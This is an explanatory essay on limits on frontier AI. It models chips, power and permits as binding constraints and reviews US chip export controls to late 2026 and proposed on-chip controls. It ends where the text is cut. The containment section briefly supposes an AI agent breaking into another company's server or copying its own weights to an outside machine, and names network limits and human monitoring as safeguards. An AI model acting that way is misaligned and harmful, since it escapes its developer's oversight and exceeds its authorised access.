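# Chips, model weights, power and permits: which limits on frontier AI bind

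## What a binding constraint is, and what a limit on AI could be for

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. A government that wants to limit these systems can act on four things. It can restrict the chips or the electricity, withhold the permits a company needs to build a data centre and connect it to the grid, or set rules for the finished model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights.

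Tightening one of these limits may have no effect if another is already holding a company back. A company with chips in a warehouse and no electricity to run them loses no usable computing power when a government takes some of the idle chips away. Economists call the limit that determines the outcome the binding constraint, and the idea is precise enough to quantify once it is clear how a model is made.

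### How companies make and run a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is processing power, counted in chips or in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP).

Before training, a model is a long list of numbers with no useful values. To train it, the chips run text and other data through the model, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. They repeat this over a large share of the text on the internet. The final numbers are the weights, and they are the product, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running it is called inference. A user types a question, and the chips use the weights to work out a reply.

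*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ operations and a single chatbot reply something like 10¹⁴, so one training run equals roughly a trillion replies. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, who would reach that total after a thousand questions each. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute. The final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models.

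All of this happens in data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes the standard unit as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 Nvidia chips. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. The chips produce so much heat in a small space that they need liquid cooling. Less than half of the electricity that enters the site reaches the chips, because cooling and other equipment use the rest. The plans for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, call for one gigawatt (a billion watts) of power, about as much as the city of Seattle uses on average. The site would cover 875 acres, cost $32 billion and take about two years to build.

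No company can build such a data centre without permission. Builders in the United States file for permits with local authorities, as Epoch AI notes in its account of how it tracks data centres. They also need the grid operator's approval to connect, and an air permit if the site's generators emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. From here on, "permits" means all of these approvals.

### Binding and slack

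The term "binding constraint" comes from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed limits. *Graphical Analysis*, a teaching note from Columbia University (Federgruen 1997), describes a factory that makes two models of shelf, S and LX, and earns $260 on each S and $245 on each LX. The S assembly line can make up to 1,900 shelves a month and the LX line up to 1,400, and both models also need time on the same stamping and forming machines. The most profitable plan is to make 1,900 S shelves and 650 LX shelves a month. This leaves the LX line with unused capacity, called slack, of 750 shelves a month. The S line's capacity is a binding constraint because it has no slack.

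The owner would pay nothing to expand the LX line by one shelf, since it already has spare capacity, but would pay up to $137.50 to expand the S line by one. The extra S shelf earns $260 but uses the forming time of half an LX shelf, which would have earned $122.50. The value of one more unit of a limited input is its shadow price (Federgruen's term is dual price), which is zero while the constraint has slack. A shadow price also holds only over a range. Once the S line can make more than about 2,133 shelves a month, the stamping machines become the limit, and the S line's shadow price drops to $15.

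Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied this idea to economic policy. A poor country's economy usually has dozens of problems, and its government can fix only a few. They advised governments to find the constraint with the highest shadow price and focus their political effort there. The size of a distortion is a poor guide to what removing it would achieve. They pointed out that a country with a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may gain almost nothing from scrapping it if growth is held back because firms see little worth investing in.

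Anyone who wants more AI output must find the binding constraint, because loosening any other gains nothing. A government that wants to limit AI can tighten any constraint within its reach, but this reduces output only after the constraint's slack is used up, so the government needs to know how much slack there is.

### A formula for usable capacity

The simplest model of an AI build-out treats chips, power and permits as ingredients in a fixed recipe. For each input *i*, let *Kᵢ* be the data-centre capacity, in gigawatts, that the input could support if the other two were plentiful. The capacity that can actually run is then the smallest of the three:

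*C* = min(*K*chips, *K*power, *K*permits)

The slack of an input is the share of it that stands idle:

*sᵢ* = 1 − *C*/*Kᵢ*

A Stanford University course page has a calculator of AI supply with the same structure as the formula above, plus memory and networking as inputs. But the calculator compares annual growth rates, while the formula compares levels. The two comparisons can give different results, because the fastest-growing input can still be the scarcest if it started far enough behind.

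Power is already measured in gigawatts. For permits, *K* is the total size of the sites that authorities have approved. To convert chips to gigawatts, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. On that basis, it estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. The formula leaves out money because an August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near future.

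In an invented country, companies own chips with a combined rating of 1.2 gigawatts, enough to fill 3.0 gigawatts of data centres. They hold permits for 2.5 gigawatts and can get 2.0 gigawatts of electricity. Electricity is the smallest of the three limits, so they run 2.0 gigawatts of data centres.

| Input | Could support | Slack | Begins to bind after a cut of | Cut that halves what runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
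| Chips | 3.0 GW | 33% | more than a third | two-thirds |
| Permits | 2.5 GW | 20% | more than a fifth | 60% |
| Power | 2.0 GW | 0% | any size | half |

If the government confiscates a quarter of the chips, enough remain for 2.25 gigawatts, so the companies still run 2.0 gigawatts. A cut of 40% leaves chips for 1.8 gigawatts, so this very severe measure reduces the companies' capacity by only a tenth. In general, cutting an input by a share *x* lowers capacity by a share (*x* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) if *x* is larger than the slack *s*, and has no effect otherwise.

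The effects of cutting several inputs do not add up either. If the government lowers the power supply to 1.5 gigawatts, the slack in chips rises to a half and the slack in permits to 40%, so either can then be cut by more before the cut has any effect. Increases are limited in the same way. Each gigawatt of new power adds a gigawatt of usable capacity until the supply reaches 2.5 gigawatts, when permits bind and more power adds nothing.

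If permits and power both limited capacity to 2.0 gigawatts, an extra gigawatt of either one alone would not raise capacity, but a small decrease in either would lower it at once. Textbooks define the shadow price by a small increase in the limit, so it misses the effect of a decrease. Lecture notes from the University of Lisbon's *Applied Operations Research* state that a binding constraint can have a shadow price of zero when it is redundant. A government can therefore restrain a company effectively by limiting an input, even when more of that input alone would not help the company expand.

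### Where the formula breaks down

Stanford University presents its calculator as a toy for teaching. Its main weakness, which the formula shares, is that it treats the recipe as fixed when developers can vary it. A developer that cannot get enough power from the grid can generate its own on site, usually from natural gas, which is called behind-the-meter power. According to Ostrovsky, Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days this way. A developer can also agree to curtailment, which means cutting its electricity use when the grid is under strain, in exchange for a connection it would not otherwise get. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption at the right hours, but she adds that companies would already be doing this if it were easy. Where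 no single site has enough power, a developer can link several by fibre-optic cable and train one model across them. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a cap set in gigawatts allows more computation every year even if nobody amends it.

Each of these takes time or money. The formula works best over a few months, when companies have to use the inputs they already have. Over a few years, the real slack in any one input is larger than the formula shows, because companies find ways around the shortage. Some of these run into another limit. For example, gas turbines can replace a grid connection but need an air permit. The permit only holds back companies that wait for it, and Epoch AI thinks xAI may have run turbines before getting permits for them.

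Another error comes from using national totals that ignore location. Chips are easy to move, but permits and power lines are tied to a place. Suppose the invented country has two regions. The first has permits for 1.5 gigawatts and power for 0.5, and the second has permits for 1.0 and power for 1.5. The national totals are still 2.5 gigawatts of permits and 2.0 of power, but only 1.5 gigawatts can run, 0.5 in the first region and 1.0 in the second. An estimate based on national totals is always an upper bound on what can run.

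The formula also doesn't account for how the capacity is used. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a company that loses a fifth of its capacity chooses which use to cut. If it believes its future depends on the next model, it will probably cut the capacity that serves customers first.

The error that matters most for policy is confusing stocks with flows. The chips already in racks and the data centres already operating are a stock, and new chips and new permits are a flow that adds to it. Most controls act on the flow. An export ban stops future shipments and a refused permit stops a new building, but neither changes *C* on the day it takes effect. Electricity is the exception, because data centres use it continuously, so an order to curtail it affects machines that are already running.

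Halting the flow of new chips would begin to matter quite soon because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that pace held and no chip ever wore out, the last two years of shipments would make up 84% of the whole stock (1 − 1/2.5²). Epoch AI likewise writes in the notes to its sales data that the last two years account for a large majority. So two years after a complete halt in shipments, the stock would be about a sixth of what it would otherwise have been.

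Growth uses up slack in the same way. In the invented country, a freeze on new permits leaves 2.5 gigawatts of approved sites, so it constrains no one at first. Ostrovsky reports that data-centre power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If the country's power supply grew at that rate, it would reach 2.5 gigawatts in about four months, and permits would then bind. A freeze on the stock of chips would take about seven months to bind, as long as permits and power both kept growing. A limit with a third of its capacity idle looks ineffective at that moment, but it may still be effective for a government willing to wait.

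### Why weights stay outside the formula

There is no *K* for weights. Chips, power and permits are inputs to a data centre, while weights are an output. Weights also can't run short. A chip running one company's job is unavailable to anyone else, but any number of people can hold the same weights file at once, and each copy costs almost nothing to make. Sastry and colleagues call such goods non-rivalrous, and add that once a developer has published a model's weights, many individuals can download the file and run it independently.

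A limit on weights cannot reduce how much anyone is able to build. A developer that secures its weights has the same chips, power and permits as before, and its next training run goes ahead on schedule. The limit governs who holds a finished model, which matters because the holder can skip training, the most expensive step. Someone with a stolen copy gets the benefit of 10²⁶ training operations without paying for them. They still need chips to run the model, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a model in 2024 took perhaps only a few dozen.

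The scarcest input limits capacity, but a model stays secret only if no copy leaks. If a developer kept a model at 20 sites, and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Better security at 19 of the sites would still leave a 1% risk at the twentieth.

### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and levers

Writers on AI policy often use "constraint" to mean several things at once. Elly Rostoum, in a commentary for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, writes that "compute is the binding constraint on frontier capability", and then identifies the policy levers as energy permitting, transmission lines, chip packaging, memory and export controls. An article from INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, makes what sounds like the opposite claim, that the constraint is no longer simply chips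 but megawatts, cooling and the grid. Both can be right, because Rostoum's "compute" is *C*, the capacity the formula gives, and the INFORMS article is about which *K* is the smallest.

A bottleneck is the scarcest input at a given time, whether or not any government controls it. A chokepoint is a stage that nearly all supply has to pass through and that a few actors control. Rostoum notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced chips behind virtually every frontier model, and TSMC would still be a chokepoint during a chip surplus. Electricity can easily be the bottleneck without being a chokepoint, since a developer can buy it from many suppliers or generate it on site.

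A lever is a limit that an authority can deliberately tighten or loosen, as a county does when it refuses a building permit. Authorities do use this lever. According to the INFORMS article, opposition from local communities and officials blocked $18 billion of data-centre projects over the previous year. It is harder to tell whether this lowered the country's capacity. If power was the bottleneck, or the developers went to the next county, the same number of chips may be running today. Tightening a limit lowers total capacity only if the limit becomes binding and developers have nowhere else to go, which is why a chokepoint is an attractive place for a lever.

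### Two aims for a limit

Governments have two separate reasons to want limits on AI. The first is to limit capability, meaning what the most powerful systems can do, by delaying or preventing the next, stronger model. The formula is relevant to this aim because more compute has so far meant more capable models. The link is loose, since better algorithms can raise capability without extra compute.

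The second aim is containment, which means keeping an existing model under its developer's control. The developer can lose control in two ways, which have different remedies. The first is that someone outside the developer gets the weights, because a thief copies the file, an employee leaks it, or the developer publishes it and later regrets doing so. After that, no authority can be sure of recovering every copy.

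In the other, the weights never move. Developers increasingly give their models tools, such as a web browser or the ability to write and run programs, and let them work through long tasks with little supervision. A model used this way is called an agent. An agent can send commands over the network from inside its developer's data centre, and if it breaks into another company's server, it has acted outside its authorised bounds. Developers can guard against this by controlling the agent's network connections and permissions and having someone watch it who can stop it, but not by protecting the weights from theft. Both can happen together if an agent uses its access to copy its own weights to a machine outside.

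The aims call for limits of very different sizes. A limit meant to stop a bigger training run can be set in gigawatts. A single copy of a model needs hardware on roughly the scale of one cabinet of 72 chips. That cabinet draws about 100 kilowatts, a twenty-thousandth of the invented country's 2.0 gigawatts. A government could halve the country's capacity and delay the next model considerably, and still leave enough to run thousands of copies of the existing one.

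## The case for controlling chips

Data, algorithms and model weights are easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object that sits in one place and draws power. Advocates of chip controls base their case on this difference. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of the argument in 2024, naming four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a large site. A recent frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 12,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022) busy for a hundred days at full rated speed. Developers usually get less than half that speed, so they need more than twice as many chips. A building that holds that many chips is hard to hide, as are its cooling equipment and power lines.

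Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep everyone else from using them. It is quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips, look up how much arithmetic each one does, and set a numerical threshold. There is no comparable unit for the quality of an algorithm. A few companies dominate chip design, advanced lithography and fabrication, so a government that can direct those companies can reach nearly every buyer.

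Sastry and colleagues saw three uses for compute controls. A government could find out who can build which AI systems, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. It could steer chips towards some users and away from others, or change the overall pace of AI progress. It could also enforce rules by building limits into the hardware. The researchers disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable, and they accepted that compute controls would miss dangerous systems that need little compute, such as some specialised military models.

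The argument is strongest for companies that want to own chips, but companies can also rent them. A developer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and a satellite image of the building doesn't show who its customers are. The most recent US rule is meant to address this problem.

### Who can refuse whom

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and the finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. ASML can refuse to sell to any chip factory, and the Dutch government can block ASML's exports by denying a licence. Factories also need tools from other suppliers, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan, and rely on the suppliers' engineers for maintenance, so a toolmaker keeps some power over a factory after the sale.

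Nvidia and its rival AMD design AI chips but own no factories, so they depend on TSMC to manufacture the chips. TSMC can refuse a designer's business, and very few other factories could do the work.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to it in stacks and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A designer refused by one could buy from the other two, so refusing to supply memory only works if all three do it. A packaging company then combines the processor and the memory into a single unit. TSMC does much of this itself, and specialist assembly firms do the rest.

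Nvidia then sells the finished chips to customers it chooses, and the data-centre operators who buy them choose whom to rent them to. Sastry and colleagues describe the whole chain as highly inelastic, meaning output cannot rise quickly when demand does. A company that loses a supplier can't expect a new one to appear soon.

Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but US law reaches most of it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to items made abroad with certain American technology or tools. A chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence to go to China, even if it never enters the United States.

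US rules also require chip factories and packagers to help enforce export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department branch that runs those controls, set out the companies' duties in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance because the US government has approved the designer. Without this check, a Chinese company could set up a design firm in a third country and have TSMC make its chips.

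In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in China and some other countries (National Law Review, 2026). The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, whose chip designers face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

### US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to restrict sales to foreign buyers, above all Chinese ones. These export controls can hold back Chinese developers, but they do not limit what an American company may buy for use at home. A government that wanted to slow the development of the most capable American models would need a different rule, which could use the same chokepoints.

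BIS released the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) indicates that they covered advanced chips, the tools for making them, and their use in supercomputers. A year later BIS tightened the chip and tool controls. According to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Korea Times, the 2023 changes stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering high-end Nvidia chips through their overseas affiliates, and many then began renting computing power abroad, especially in South-East Asia.

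In December 2024 BIS added two foreign direct product rules and the first controls on high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the package as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own semiconductor industry.

The most ambitious plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, never operated. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and controlled exports of certain model weights. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

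In December 2025 the administration relaxed the controls, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers with a 25% fee for the US government. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. BIS had reviewed applications for such sales under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them, until a January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review.

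On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) disclosed the licence records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. If all the approved chips were H200s, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts each, they would fill about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

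Hardly any of the approved chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped as of May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped sending H200s to China. Something other than the number of approvals therefore limited deliveries in the first half of the year. Nvidia says the licences carry strict conditions, which may explain part of the gap between approvals and deliveries.

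### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first US export control aimed directly at large-scale renting of advanced AI chips. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

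Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. It does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result (2,000 × 8). Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold is

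12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from TechCrunch, for either the H100 or the H200. Newer chips have higher ratings, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

For a frontier developer, 750 H100s is very little. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, they would need more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations. But they could run about twenty copies of a finished model if each copy takes a few dozen chips, which is Sastry and colleagues' estimate for 2024. The threshold therefore hinders large training runs far more than modest use of existing models. WilmerHale calls it notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

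A customer can't get around the threshold by spreading its work over several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, including through digital links. A Chinese developer might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators to serve customers or run small experiments. But if it joined the sites to train one model, they would start to look like linked data centres. Law firms differ in how they describe what counts towards the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing power that one restricted company receives, while WilmerHale refers to the access that all such companies receive at a site. On WilmerHale's reading, two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would push a data centre over the limit.

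The rule covers indirect beneficiaries as well as direct customers. A Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. A customer from an unrestricted country also falls under the rule if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppliers must ask a data centre who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. The only exception is for recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided they generate no new content. Katten warns that a passage in the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exception.

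The same rule added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips reach prohibited users. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so Google or Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a local company can't. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

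Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS is using the supply of new chips to control those already installed. It can't remove the chips from a building in Johor, but the operator will want the next generation and may give up a Chinese tenant to get it.

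It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. Export law covers commodities, software and technology that cross a border or change hands, and a company that rents out a chip keeps the chip. WilmerHale points out that, for this reason, BIS used to advise cloud providers that computing services fell outside the regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it the missing authority, but Congress has not passed it. In the rule, BIS gets around this by regulating the hardware. If an operator switches chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, BIS treats the switch as an "in-country transfer", even though the chips stay where they are.

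The argument is fairly conventional for new shipments, since US export rules have long restricted items according to their use. It is weaker for chips that reached a data centre before the rule existed, and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for their operators. BIS asserts that an older rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable".

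### Leakage and effect

Renting was a large loophole before November, though nobody has published a firm figure for its size. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. GB300 servers use Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. If the account is right, the export ban changed where Moonshot used the chips but did not stop it from using them. Moonshot would also have thought the chips worth going abroad for, which suggests that Chinese alternatives were not good enough or too scarce.

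Fedasiuk also cited Singapore, which accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such figures can reflect where buyers are billed rather than where the chips end up.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly enforcement can move. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods, and BIS will normally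 refuse it.

By then the case had become a political scandal. Lau and colleagues report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China rejects the allegation. The US listed the companies because of the risk that they would divert chips, and no court has found that they did. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which denies any diversion and plans to challenge the decision, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

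Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, objected that the listing would do almost nothing. Commerce had left out the special foreign direct product rule it had attached to earlier Chinese listings, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues in response that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters only for less powerful chips.

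The best evidence so far on the effect of the November rule comes from people in the Chinese industry. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the new restrictions and American efforts to stop Chinese firms from training on the outputs of US models amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. His essay "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" had circulated widely in the industry before it was taken down. Zhang Yi, head of the research firm iiMedia, expected acute pressure on the training of large models and on data-centre construction. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, saw almost no impact on firms like his, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

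This fits a threshold that permits modest use and blocks large training runs. But these people spoke within weeks of the rule's release, while existing tenants could still use the 90-day transition. They described what they expected, and nobody could yet have measured a delay to a Chinese model.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon enact several of these controls. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, but it has passed one every year for the last half century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to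 rein in chip sales* (2026), thought President Trump would have to sign it because he wants the defence spending.

According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, so they may be describing different drafts. The bill would also restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which could give the November rule the statutory basis it may lack. A ban that starts at the Blackwell generation would leave decisions on the older H200 to the Commerce Department.

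The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls directly to foreign toolmakers. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one lets them do so with US permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the company and the Dutch government have a lot at stake in those negotiations.

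The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

### Controls built into the chip

A location check is the simplest control of this kind. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,500 kilometres. China's southernmost province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone has copied the key out of it.

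Location tracking is also the closest to general use. Eastland writes that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called it untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. Software running on an operator's own machines is easier for the operator to cheat than a function built into the silicon. Location checks also don't stop a developer in Beijing from renting a chip in Malaysia, since the chip's reported location would be correct.

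Metering could help with that. The chip would count its operations, or the hours it has run in a large cluster, and send a signed total to a regulator. Cloud companies already measure use to bill their customers, which is enough if the operator is honest. Metering that a dishonest operator could not falsify is much less developed. It would have to distinguish a large training run from the same amount of ordinary use without revealing the customer's data, so Sastry and colleagues list "privacy-preserving workload monitoring" among their proposals.

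The most powerful proposal is to make chips run only with a digital permit that expires after a certain period or number of operations. Without a valid permit, a chip would slow down or stop. A government could then control chips that are already installed, as it can by restricting their electricity supply, and a smuggled chip would stop working when its permit lapsed. Sastry and colleagues also list related proposals to limit how many chips can connect to one another, so that they could run models but not train large ones, or to require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start.

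These stronger controls remain proposals. They need a key that nobody can extract and a counter that nobody can reset, even though the owner can take the machine apart. Chips already sold without the necessary hardware would keep working without a permit. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some compute-governance measures were being piloted while others still needed fundamental research. The Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, would require only a way to track chips, not a way to switch them off.

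### Smuggling, substitutes and power over users

Chips are easier to smuggle than most other strategic goods, and a single unguarded route may be enough. New prohibitions don't necessarily help, since smugglers already break the existing ones. In Schneider's podcast *Jensen Returns*, McGuire and Peter Harrell, another former Biden official, discuss why the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Remote Access Security Act do nothing about smuggling.

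Supporters of controls reply that a limit can work even if some chips get through. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips at one site or a few linked sites, and a buyer who has to collect them through front companies pays more and waits longer. The Megaspeed case weakens this reply, because the company was an official Nvidia partner and could buy openly in large quantities. Customer checks and location tracking are better suited to that kind of diversion than another sales ban. Fedasiuk, who supports the November rule, said its success would depend on enforcement.

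Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and Chinese developers that switch to them leave the supply chain that the United States can control. Until recently, these developers often ran their models on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers but preferred Nvidia's for training. AFP reports that DeepSeek is said to be training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Zhang expects the shift to become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software work well together.

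The controls on tools and memory answer this objection. A Chinese company can design a good AI chip and still lack a factory that can make it in quantity, and the factory needs lithography machines and other equipment that the United States and its allies can withhold. The Match Act therefore matters even though it doesn't mention Nvidia sales. If the tool controls hold, restrictions on Nvidia chips could hold China back for several years until its own production catches up. If they fail, the restrictions will have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. How much either outcome matters depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, and on whether training becomes efficient enough to need fewer of them.

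The last objection would apply even if the controls worked perfectly. When a supply chain has few firms, those firms and the governments that regulate them have power over everyone who depends on chips. Sastry and colleagues warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic information, and the concentration of power. With a location tracker, Nvidia or the US government could see where a foreign customer keeps its hardware. With an expiring licence, either could shut that hardware down, and so could a hacker with a stolen key.

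Recent events show that governments can use this power for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. The H200 licences came with a 25% fee. After Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation over the Megaspeed scandal, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and the directors reinstated him eleven days after he left. Harrell said on Schneider's podcast that he did not know what the president had offered in return, but that a president could promise future export licences, among other things.

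As safeguards, Sastry and colleagues proposed exempting small-scale computing, using methods that protect privacy, reviewing the list of controlled technologies regularly, and reserving compute controls for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. Requiring several parties to agree before anyone could block or approve a training run would also make it harder for one government to abuse the power. The November rule partly follows the first suggestion by exempting tenants with fewer than 750 H100s in most countries. But a single agency decides who gets a licence, and foreign data centres that depend on American chips have no say in its decisions beyond sending comments.

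## The case for controlling model weights

Chip controls make it hard to train a frontier model but do much less to stop someone from running one that already exists. Once a developer has built a dangerous model, a limit on training cannot keep it from anyone who gets a copy of the weights.

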